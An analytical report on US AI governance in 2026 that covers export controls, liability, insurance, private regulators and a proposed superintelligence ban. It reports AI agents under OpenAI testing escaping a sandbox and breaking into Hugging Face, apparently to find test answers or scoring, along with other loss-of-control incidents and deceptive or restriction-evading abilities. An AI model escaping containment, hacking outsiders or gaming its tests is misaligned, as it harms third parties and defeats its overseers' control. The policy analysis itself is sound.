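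In May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned that a government that vets models could extract concessions from their developers. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work on "shared government priorities" and a significant amount of computing power. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic may have wanted to do all of it, but it is hard for a company to refuse such requests while its main product is off the market.

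Some critics wanted the government to do more. The main objection to the June order in an article for Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, is that the reviews are voluntary, so developers can refuse them. This is a serious weakness of the framework as written. In practice, the threat of export controls gave developers a strong reason to cooperate, but it is a poor substitute for a legal duty because companies have to guess when officials will carry it out.

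### Hayek's conditions for emergency powers

Hayek accepted emergency measures, such as the slaughter of diseased cattle, only if the law defined them in advance, courts could review them and the government paid compensation. In *The Political Order of a Free People* (1979), he added that governments had always used emergencies as a pretext for eroding liberty. He suggested that whoever declares an emergency should not gain the extra powers.

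The controls on Anthropic met these conditions poorly. Farmers know which diseases can make them lose their herds, but a developer who in May read the rule about military intelligence users could hardly have guessed that officials would use it to remove a commercial chatbot from the American market. Lutnick both identified the danger and imposed the restriction, which applied "until further notice". Export law also doesn't compensate companies for lost sales.

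Court review was possible but limited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from most of the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a company generally has to show that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers. Anthropic negotiated over the controls instead of suing. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiating may be more effective, and it probably is, because developers have good reason to stay on good terms with the officials who will review their next models. For the same reason, the companies with the strongest complaints may never challenge the legality of such orders in court.

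Hayek's conditions would still allow a government to act within hours, because the law could authorise an immediate suspension and have a judge review it afterwards. The need for speed is therefore a good argument for an emergency power, but not for leaving its limits undefined.

### What the orders did to the market

Officials controlled how much access companies could sell, though they never set the price of a model. Anthropic could not sell any access to Fable 5 for 18 days, and OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group for 12 days. Officials then had to decide who got access, as under the price controls that Hayek criticised. Early access is commercially valuable because a security firm that gets a new model a month before its rivals can find flaws that they would miss.

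New developers were at a disadvantage, even though no rule kept them out of the market. They could not design their models or safeguards around a standard they were not allowed to read, while established developers attended the briefings and knew the officials. According to Fortune (2026), smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. There is little sign that the large developers arranged this advantage, as Stigler might have suspected, since Anthropic asked for rules that apply equally to everyone and OpenAI also objected to the process.

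The orders almost completely fail Hayek's demand for general rules, because they applied to one company at a time and officials decided case by case. By August the framework had improved on this by giving the invited companies some idea of what to expect. It still fell short of his requirement that rules be known in advance, because only some companies were allowed to read it.

The benefits are hard to judge because much of the evidence is secret. Giving security firms a new model before attackers can use it is sensible and may already have prevented serious damage. The suspension of Fable looks much less worthwhile. It interrupted the work of a huge number of customers to close a bypass that apparently gave attackers nothing new. It also showed foreign companies that they could lose an American model overnight. Ball told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that this defeated the purpose of the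 government's own programme to promote exports of American AI.

The federal approach imposed fairly little regulation. It involved no published safety plans or annual audits, and it delayed each model by less than three weeks. California's SB 53 requires far more paperwork, but a developer can comply by reading the law and following it, and no official can use the law to keep the developer's model off the market. Under the federal approach, a developer had to find out what officials wanted and hope they would not change their minds. By Hayek's test, this is much worse than California's law. Someone who opposes AI laws mainly because they threaten the free market should therefore object more to what the Trump administration did in June than to most of the state laws it wants to override.

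### What a statute would have to settle

The critics disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but most of them want Congress to replace informal control with a law. Londoño wants limits on what officials may do and clear criteria that apply only to significant risks. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, as long as the government disclosed the restriction, the company could go to court and Congress could overrule it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal two days before Lutnick's letter, asking for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

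A law along these lines might let the commerce secretary suspend a model immediately for up to ten days. To extend the suspension, he would have to give the developer his evidence and persuade a judge that the model met published criteria for danger. Judges already examine classified evidence in closed hearings, so the government would not have to reveal its methods to attackers. It could also publish what its hacking test covers while keeping the details secret.

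Writing the criteria would be harder. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the technique in Amazon's report would have scored very low on the first criterion, so an agreed scale might have prevented or shortened the suspension. But Congress should not simply adopt a scale written by the companies it would apply to, for the reasons Adam Smith gave.

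The June order and the framework also focus on the period just before release, which may be too late. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so while OpenAI was still testing them. A review before release would have come too late to stop that escape, although The Next Web presents the incident as the kind of problem such a review should address. A statute would also have to cover testing inside the company, as the state laws on safety plans already do.

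Congress had not passed such a law by the start of December. The Center for American Progress names the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. In October, Londoño still found few clear limits on the government's power to punish AI companies (*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, 2026). The Center had called for hearings on the Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions, in the next Congress if the current one refused. Hearings will be easier to arrange from January, when Democrats take control of the House and gain the power to demand the documents the administration has withheld.

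## Liability, insurance and competing private regulators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so the harm was an externality. The traditional remedy is liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one causes. Liability needs no regulator, but it has serious gaps, which compulsory insurance and private regulators are meant to fill.

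### The Hugging Face case

According to a complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. They accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face thinks they were looking for the answers to their hacking test, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored it.

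Hugging Face was in an unusually good position to win damages. OpenAI itself announced that its agents were responsible, and it could easily pay. In September it was seeking investment at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A California law in force since January also stops developers from arguing in court that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

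Yet Hugging Face chose not to sue. Its chief executive instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by late July. A private deal can be much quicker than a trial, but a victim negotiating for itself has little reason to hold out for changes that would mainly protect others.

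In September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, helped file a class action against OpenAI under California's computer fraud law, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The plaintiffs want the court to stop OpenAI's AI agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

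California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on November 16. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for someone who interferes with rights that a whole community shares. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

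OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found. There is some truth in this. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But these incidents would not be a defence if OpenAI misled people about its own.

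The possible penalties are very hard to predict. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. A single violation would cost each entity a trivial amount, but courts have sometimes counted each person deceived as a separate violation, and a million deceived users would then cost each entity $2.5 billion. The laws behind the suit apply to every business in the state, but a developer reading them in June could not have learned which safeguards would be enough.

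### Harm larger than the company

Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion in harm this year. A $100 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, but it cannot pay more than the $5 billion it owns.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
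|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 1% | 0.2% | |
| Expected harm to society | $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Expected payments by the developer | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million |

The precaution is worth four times its cost to society. The developer would save only $40 million by spending $100 million, so it declines.

With these numbers, only a developer with more than $12.5 billion in assets would gain from buying the precaution. The largest AI companies are worth far more than that, so liability gives them a good reason to prevent an accident of this size. Smaller developers have much less reason to do so, and no developer has enough reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt any company.

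Most accident law uses negligence instead of strict liability, so a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. This helps a little, because a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing after an accident and would save the full $50 million. But that is still only half of what the precaution costs.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when a small accident could easily have been a huge one. If twenty minor accidents happen for every $50 billion catastrophe, and the developer could pay only $5 billion after the catastrophe, adding $2.25 billion to the damages for each minor accident would make up the missing $45 billion. The idea suits cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the damage was limited but the loss of control was serious. Its weakness is that a court would have to guess how many minor accidents happen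 for each catastrophe.

### Compulsory insurance

The government could also make the developer insure against the full $50 billion. A break-even insurer would charge $500 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. Spending $100 million on the precaution would then save the developer $400 million in premiums, so it would take the precaution without any official having chosen it.

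This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, so the insurer needs inspectors. Without them, the premium stays the same and the developer saves nothing by taking the precaution, whereas it would have saved $40 million if uninsured.

A few private regulators already exist for ordinary business uses of AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, certifies AI agents against its own standard. Avani Desai, who runs the auditing firm Schellman, describes a scheme run jointly by the start-up and an accountants' association that includes quarterly testing (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*).

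Catastrophes are much harder to insure because insurers have no record to base premiums on, as car insurers do with millions of past accidents. If experts' estimates of the risk that a developer would cause a $50 billion loss ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the break-even premium for covering that loss would range from $50 million to $2.5 billion. Many insurers would refuse to offer cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies.

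Unpredictable courts make this worse. By the 1980s, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment were struggling to afford or even find insurance because nobody could predict what juries would award. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes this episode and makes a good case that vague liability can drive useful products off the market. States later capped some kinds of damages and tightened the standards for scientific evidence, and Ball thinks this made the system more predictable.

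The loss may also be too large for insurers to cover. Nuclear power had this problem, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each American nuclear site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the cost, up to a total of about $16 billion. The law protects them from claims beyond that, so part of the risk of a very large accident still falls on the public.

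Partial cover can still be enough to change a company's behaviour. If the developer in the example had to buy only $15 billion of cover, the precaution would lower its break-even premium by $120 million, more than the precaution costs. Nuclear operators also have a reason to worry about each other's safety because they share the bill for an accident, whereas AI developers currently have little financial reason to care whether a rival's model escapes.

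More insurance doesn't help when nobody can trace the harm. If a terrorist builds a weapon with advice from three chatbots and a textbook, the victims may never learn which developers to sue. Insurers won't charge much to cover claims that nobody can prove, so premiums would give developers too little reason to prevent this kind of misuse.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed in 2019 that the government create a market in regulation. Their proposal has three main steps.

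1. The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve those outcomes, and takes away the licence of any that fail.
3. It requires every developer to buy oversight from one of them. The developer chooses its regulator, but must then obey that regulator's rules.

Suppose the government set a limit on how often AI agents under test may break into outsiders' computers. One private regulator might make its clients test agents only on machines with no internet connection. A rival might allow a connection but watch every action the agents take. Developers would favour whichever was cheaper or interfered less with their research, and the government would check that both regulators kept break-ins below the limit.

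Competing private regulators are attractive because no official has to know the best method of regulation. This applies Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge to regulators as well as companies. Private regulators can also pay enough to hire engineers who would otherwise work for the developers, and a regulator that invented a better test could profit from it.

In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman describe a lighter version in which licensed "independent verification organizations" design and run the tests. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a group that campaigns for this model. Hadfield and Freedman argue that only elected governments can legitimately decide how much risk the public should accept. They also point out that insurers cannot price AI risks until the state establishes in law who is responsible for which harms.

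### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper, would make the system voluntary. Government-licensed private bodies would certify developers that met a high standard of care, and certification would protect a developer from most lawsuits over what its customers did with its models. A developer could stay out and face those lawsuits without that protection.

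The protection covers only misuse by customers, which Ball compares to fraud by telephone. The victims can't sue the phone company, and if they could, phone companies would have to pay for much of the country's crime. But he thinks a developer could and probably should be liable if its own model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face a year later.

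The comparison is good up to a point, since nobody could offer a general-purpose technology if they had to pay for everything people did with it. But a phone company doesn't listen to calls, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe and can watch for people who try to get around that refusal. Ball himself lists such monitoring among the tasks that only developers can do. It is reasonable to make a developer pay for failing to prevent a crime when it could have done so cheaply.

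A bigger problem is that legal protection is worth least to the companies that most need a reason to be careful. If the $50 billion accident in the example resulted from misuse, protection from lawsuits would save the developer $50 million a year on average, so the developer would not spend $100 million on the precaution to get it. The offer would appeal much more to a company rich enough to pay large damages, but such a company already has a good reason to be careful.

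Ball's proposal would also take away some victims' right to sue so that developers will agree to oversight. A libertarian who follows Block could therefore like the proposal less than ordinary liability, even though developers could choose whether to join.

### Bills so far

Legislators have borrowed from both designs. The pending FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's because its verifiers are compulsory. California's SB 813, which was introduced in 2025 but did not pass that year, would have let private bodies certify developers and given those certified some protection in court.

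A bill introduced in Ohio offers a weaker reward than Ball's. A court would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had submitted to a licensed verifier, but a victim could still win by proving otherwise. This is probably better for the public, since a developer that fooled its verifier could still have to pay. No regulatory market for frontier AI is operating yet, so the best evidence about how one would work comes from other industries.

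### Would the regulators be lenient?

The obvious objection to competing private regulators is that developers will choose the most lenient one. Credit rating agencies are the usual example. Before 2008, the banks that turned home loans into bonds paid the agencies to rate them, and could switch to another agency. Government rules made high ratings valuable by limiting which bonds banks and insurers could safely hold. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 per cent of that year's top-rated ones, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis.

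Bad forecasts were also to blame, since the agencies' models underestimated the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices. But there is direct evidence that competition lowered standards. In a 2011 paper, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from the two leaders, the leaders' corporate bond ratings became more generous and worse at predicting which companies would default. This is a serious problem for the argument that competition among regulators would improve regulation.

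Hadfield and Clark's main answer is that the government would grade private regulators by results, which nobody did for rating agencies before the crisis. That could work for frequent harms. If one regulator's clients had ten break-ins a year and another's had one, officials could see which regulator to drop. Grading by results can't work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because careless and excellent regulators would both have perfect records until it happened, much as rating agencies' records looked good while house prices were rising.

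Changing who hires and pays the inspector is a more promising safeguard. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of the factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The true figure was 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

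Legislators could copy the Gujarat system for AI by collecting a fee from each developer and assigning its inspector. Random assignment would remove much of the competition for customers, but inspectors could still compete for licences, and the government could send more work to those whose findings held up when rechecked. The Illinois audit law and the FRONTIER Act are both meant to protect inspectors' independence while letting developers hire them. The Gujarat results suggest that independence is harder to protect this way.

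A market for private regulation may also be unsuitable with so few customers. A regulator with two clients would lose about half its income if one left. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch. Government assessors would still need enough expertise and staff to keep up with every release, and the FAA fell behind in this way with the 737 MAX.

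### The Joint Commitment

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump at the White House. The agreement is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that the monitoring worked, and an independent committee of the board would receive the reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Mascellino notes that it creates no new legal requirements.

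The agreement originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies promised to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

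Desai complains that the agreement doesn't define who may audit or what counts as a conflict of interest. Her firm sells AI audits, so stricter qualifications could bring it business, but she is right that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A company could even have its controls audited by the firm that designed them.

Free-market writers have reason to like a voluntary agreement. The Cato Institute's Juan Londoño calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI in many ways a positive step, though he thinks it leaves questions open (Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Similar promises have a mixed record. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that American chemical companies in a voluntary programme called Responsible Care had improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside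 it. The programme had no real penalties at the time, so companies could join for their reputation and change little.

American nuclear operators did much better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects every plant and reports its findings to the operators' chief executives. Its ratings can affect a plant's insurance premiums, and it has the backing of a federal regulator that can shut a plant down. The six AI companies have inspections, but no insurance premiums tied to the results and no comparable regulator. Their agreement mentions that laws may eventually be needed, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

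The signers also promised to meet regularly and agree on best practices, which raises Adam Smith's worry about rules that companies write for themselves. Some cooperation is valuable, since a developer that finds a new danger should warn the others. Ball suggests that a government or private body should handle this information sharing, because companies that share information directly risk breaking competition law.

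### Market tools that depend on the state

Liability, compulsory insurance and private regulation all leave developers free to set their own prices, but these measures can still limit how much developers supply. If no insurer will sell the cover that the law requires, the requirement is in effect a ban. The government could avoid this by requiring only as much cover as insurers will sell, or by selling cover itself, though officials would then set the premium and could easily get it wrong.

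Compulsory insurance can be very expensive for newcomers. A start-up with the same 1 per cent risk as the developer in the example would pay at least $150 million a year for $15 billion of cover. A start-up with a much safer model would pay much less, because the premium depends on the model's risk rather than the developer's size. This treats developers more equally than the revenue thresholds in the American state laws do. Private regulators would also raise the cost of entry, but a developer rejected by one could apply to another, which would be impossible under a single licensing agency.

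Liability law is general, but developers often learn what it requires only after a court rules. Licensed private regulators would publish their rules in advance, but two developers might then follow different rules for the same kind of model. This would depart from Hayek's demand for equal treatment, although each developer would have chosen its regulator.

Lawsuits are expensive. Ball cites estimates that only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims. Even so, strict liability for harm from a developer's own tests, with compulsory insurance up to a limit, would probably be worth its cost, because such harm is easier to trace than misuse by customers and only the developer can prevent it. There is a good case for using regulatory markets to control frequent harms, but a poor one for relying on them to prevent rare catastrophes.

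These schemes use prices or competition to do work that officials would otherwise do, but they all need the state. Courts or legislators must decide what counts as harm and who owes what to whom. The state must also compel developers to take part, because a company that expects to go bankrupt after a catastrophe has little reason to insure against it. A strict libertarian would accept the courts but reject the compulsion. Supporters of compulsion can reply that the law already protects shareholders from a bankrupt company's debts by limiting their liability to what they invested. Compulsory insurance would bring AI developers closer to Eucken's principle that those who take the profits should also bear the liability.

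## Proposals to ban superintelligent AI

Some legislators want to ban the most dangerous kind of AI because insurance cannot cover an accident that kills everyone. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses humans at almost every intellectual task.

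### What the bill would outlaw

Sanders's bill would permanently ban AI systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

The sponsors' first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, went further by including systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president said on the day they announced the bill that a model the company had just released might count as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals human reasoning. The summary's original wording could have banned that model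 immediately.

A second ban covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill defines as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it. Others include the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

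The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take years. The Senate did not confirm a director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until July 2013, three years after Congress created the agency.

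After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This resembles the licensing system for medicines but starts earlier. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and their companies what MeriTalk describes as a "corporate death penalty", in which the government revokes a company's charter and dissolves it.

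The bill had not become law by the start of December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Newsweek reported that Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in December. Trump opposes this kind of regulation and told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He could veto a bill from the new Democratic Congress.

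### The argument from irreversible harm

Supporters of a ban think some harms are too large and too permanent for the usual remedies. Liability makes a company pay only after the harm is done, and humanity may not survive losing control of a superintelligent system. A government can repeal a ban that proves mistaken, but it may be unable to reverse the effects of allowing superintelligence.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

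Delay also does permanent harm, because a later repeal by Congress would not bring back people who died of a disease that AI would have cured. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calls a ban "a profound mistake" and argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026).

Suppose superintelligence would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. Delaying it by one year would then result in 6 million more deaths. The delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, since 0.075 per cent of 8 billion people is 6 million. A 50-year ban would result in 300 million more deaths, so it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 3.75 points.

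Nobody knows either number. The ban would look much better if the calculation counted future generations or assumed that weaker AI could find many of the same cures. Casar makes the second assumption, saying the bill would leave room for medical breakthroughs because it does not pause all AI. But the arithmetic shows that a pause needs much less justification than a permanent ban, provided the pause gives researchers time to reduce the danger.

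Gary Marcus, who wants a federal AI agency, also opposes a permanent, unilateral ban, but he says the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). His objection to a unilateral ban is stronger than his objection to a permanent one, because Chinese developers could carry on, whereas Congress can repeal any statute. The bill would tell the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the American ban would take effect without them.

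### How much of today's AI the bill would cover

Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes a strong objection to the list of precursor traits. It points out that the sponsors' press release said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list, so if the press release is right, the bill would outlaw models that millions of people already use.

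The objection is right about the text, although a court would not have to accept a press release as evidence of what a model can do. If the text is read literally, the trait of deceiving humans could apply to Cicero, a program Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, because it misled some of its opponents. The ban on possession could apply to anyone who has downloaded a model that is good at hacking.

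The criminal penalties make this worse because they cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A person is reckless if they know they run a serious risk of breaking the law and go ahead anyway. Because the ban covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, an engineer who has read it knows that almost any work on a new model carries that risk. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and this wording is open to that challenge.

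The sponsors could fix much of the problem by deleting the precursor ban, or by replacing each trait with a measured level of ability. If they deleted the precursor ban, officials might be able to apply the remaining ban only after someone had built a superintelligent AI. Replacing the traits would require tests that AI licensing also lacks.

### Casar's narrower ban on self-improvement

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He called it a priority for the next Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. Reason notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

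The worry is that AI could speed up its own development. Only a few thousand people do frontier AI research, but a company could run AI systems equivalent to millions of researchers, and those systems could help build even better ones. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of machine learning, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that this could cause an "intelligence explosion". *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), published by the research group GovAI, describes such an explosion as years of progress in months or less.

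Companies have already automated some AI research. By August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research.

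Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion is uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled AI research as a set of tasks. In the model, research keeps accelerating without more chips or people only if AI becomes able to do more of the tasks, and to do them with less computing, quickly enough. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations, which used data on recent progress. The result depends heavily on how quickly efficiency improves, which outsiders can't measure well for the leading models.

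The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the Anthropic figures mean an intelligence explosion is near. He points out that AI already writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they still need engineers and have sped up only moderately. People still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and he thinks this bottleneck also helps them stay in control. But he accepts that a fully closed loop, with no people in it, could remove that control, and he considers such a loop a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence.

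A legislator still has to define where ordinary research stops. An engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in training code is using AI to improve AI, and so is a team that gives a model a three-day experiment to run. At the extreme, a model might choose the experiments, judge the results and train its successor without anyone's approval. Each step towards that extreme is small and speeds a company up a little.

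A law could require a named person to review the changes made since the last large training run before a developer starts another. Large runs are few and expensive, so inspectors could check the records. The rule would be clear, but a company could obey it while AI did 99 per cent of the research, and a tired reviewer might approve changes that nobody understood. It would also do little to slow the acceleration that METR measured, which happened with people still in charge. A ban on anything that "greatly accelerates" research would slow it, but would also stop a great deal of harmless work, such as an engineer using AI to fix a bug. Casar will have to choose between the two approaches.

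### Whether a free market can forbid a product

Hayek wrote that people should be free to produce, sell and buy anything "that may be produced or ...". That wording allows for laws that ban some products for everyone. He gave no general rule for deciding which ones, but in his view a ban would still have to apply generally, be known in advance and do more good than harm.

A ban on self-improvement suits these conditions better than a ban on superintelligence, because it limits how a company makes its product. A developer could still sell any model it built by permitted methods. In this respect, the self-improvement ban resembles the ban on phosphorus matches that Hayek discussed.

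Laissez-faire starts from the opposite presumption. Under Block's non-aggression axiom, building a machine harms nobody, so the state should intervene only when someone uses it to attack people or property, or threatens to. But even strict libertarians have made exceptions. In a 1963 essay, Murray Rothbard condemned nuclear weapons because nobody can aim them only at the guilty. Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought people could forbid activities that were too dangerous to others. He thought they sometimes owed compensation to those they stopped, but not to a man forbidden to play Russian roulette on an unwilling neighbour.

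A libertarian can support banning superintelligence if building it would gamble with everyone's life, as in Russian roulette, but not if the risk would fall mostly on people who choose to take it, as with early aeroplanes. The disagreement is then about which kind of risk superintelligence poses. A libertarian would still reject the precursor ban, because a trait that "could lead to" something dangerous falls well short of a threat.

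### How governments ended the production of CFCs

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, is the best-known case of governments abolishing a profitable product without taking over the industries that used it. The product was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays and cleaned circuit boards, but also destroyed the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Lawsuits could not correct this externality, because nobody with skin cancer could show whose emissions had caused it.

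The Montreal Protocol first froze CFC production in rich countries at its 1986 level and required them to halve it by 1998. As evidence of ozone damage grew and substitutes improved, governments agreed to end production in those countries by January 1996, with a few exemptions. Developing countries had until 2010. World consumption of CFCs fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 35,000 in 2006.

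In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency gave producers and importers tradable CFC allowances based on their 1986 business. A company that could cut production cheaply could sell its allowances to one that could not. Scarcity raised the price of CFCs, which would have given existing producers a windfall, so Congress taxed the most common ones. The tax began at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and reached $5.35 by 1995.

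Chemical companies competed to sell new refrigerants, so the government did not have to choose the substitutes. Some electronics firms found they could do without a solvent. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million. Between 1988 and 1993, the agency's estimate of the cost per kilogram fell by roughly a third, even though the goal had changed from halving production to ending it.

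The ban on CFCs did hurt some buyers. When the United States banned CFC asthma inhalers at the end of 2008, patented inhalers replaced cheap generic ones. Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that privately insured patients' average payment for an inhaler rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, fought regulation for years but came to support it when it expected to sell the replacement chemicals. This fits George Stigler's theory that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit.

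### Why superintelligence is harder to replace

People used CFCs to keep food cold or clean circuit boards, and other chemicals could do those jobs without destroying ozone. But the property that makes superintelligence useful may also make it dangerous, because a system that can out-think every medical researcher can probably out-think the people supervising it.

Narrower AI could provide some of the benefits lost under a ban. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, helps researchers discover drugs but cannot plan a coup. The bill's main definition would not cover such a program, because it outperforms humans at one task rather than at most tasks. But no one knows how much of superintelligence's value such programs could provide together, because there is no superintelligence to compare them with.

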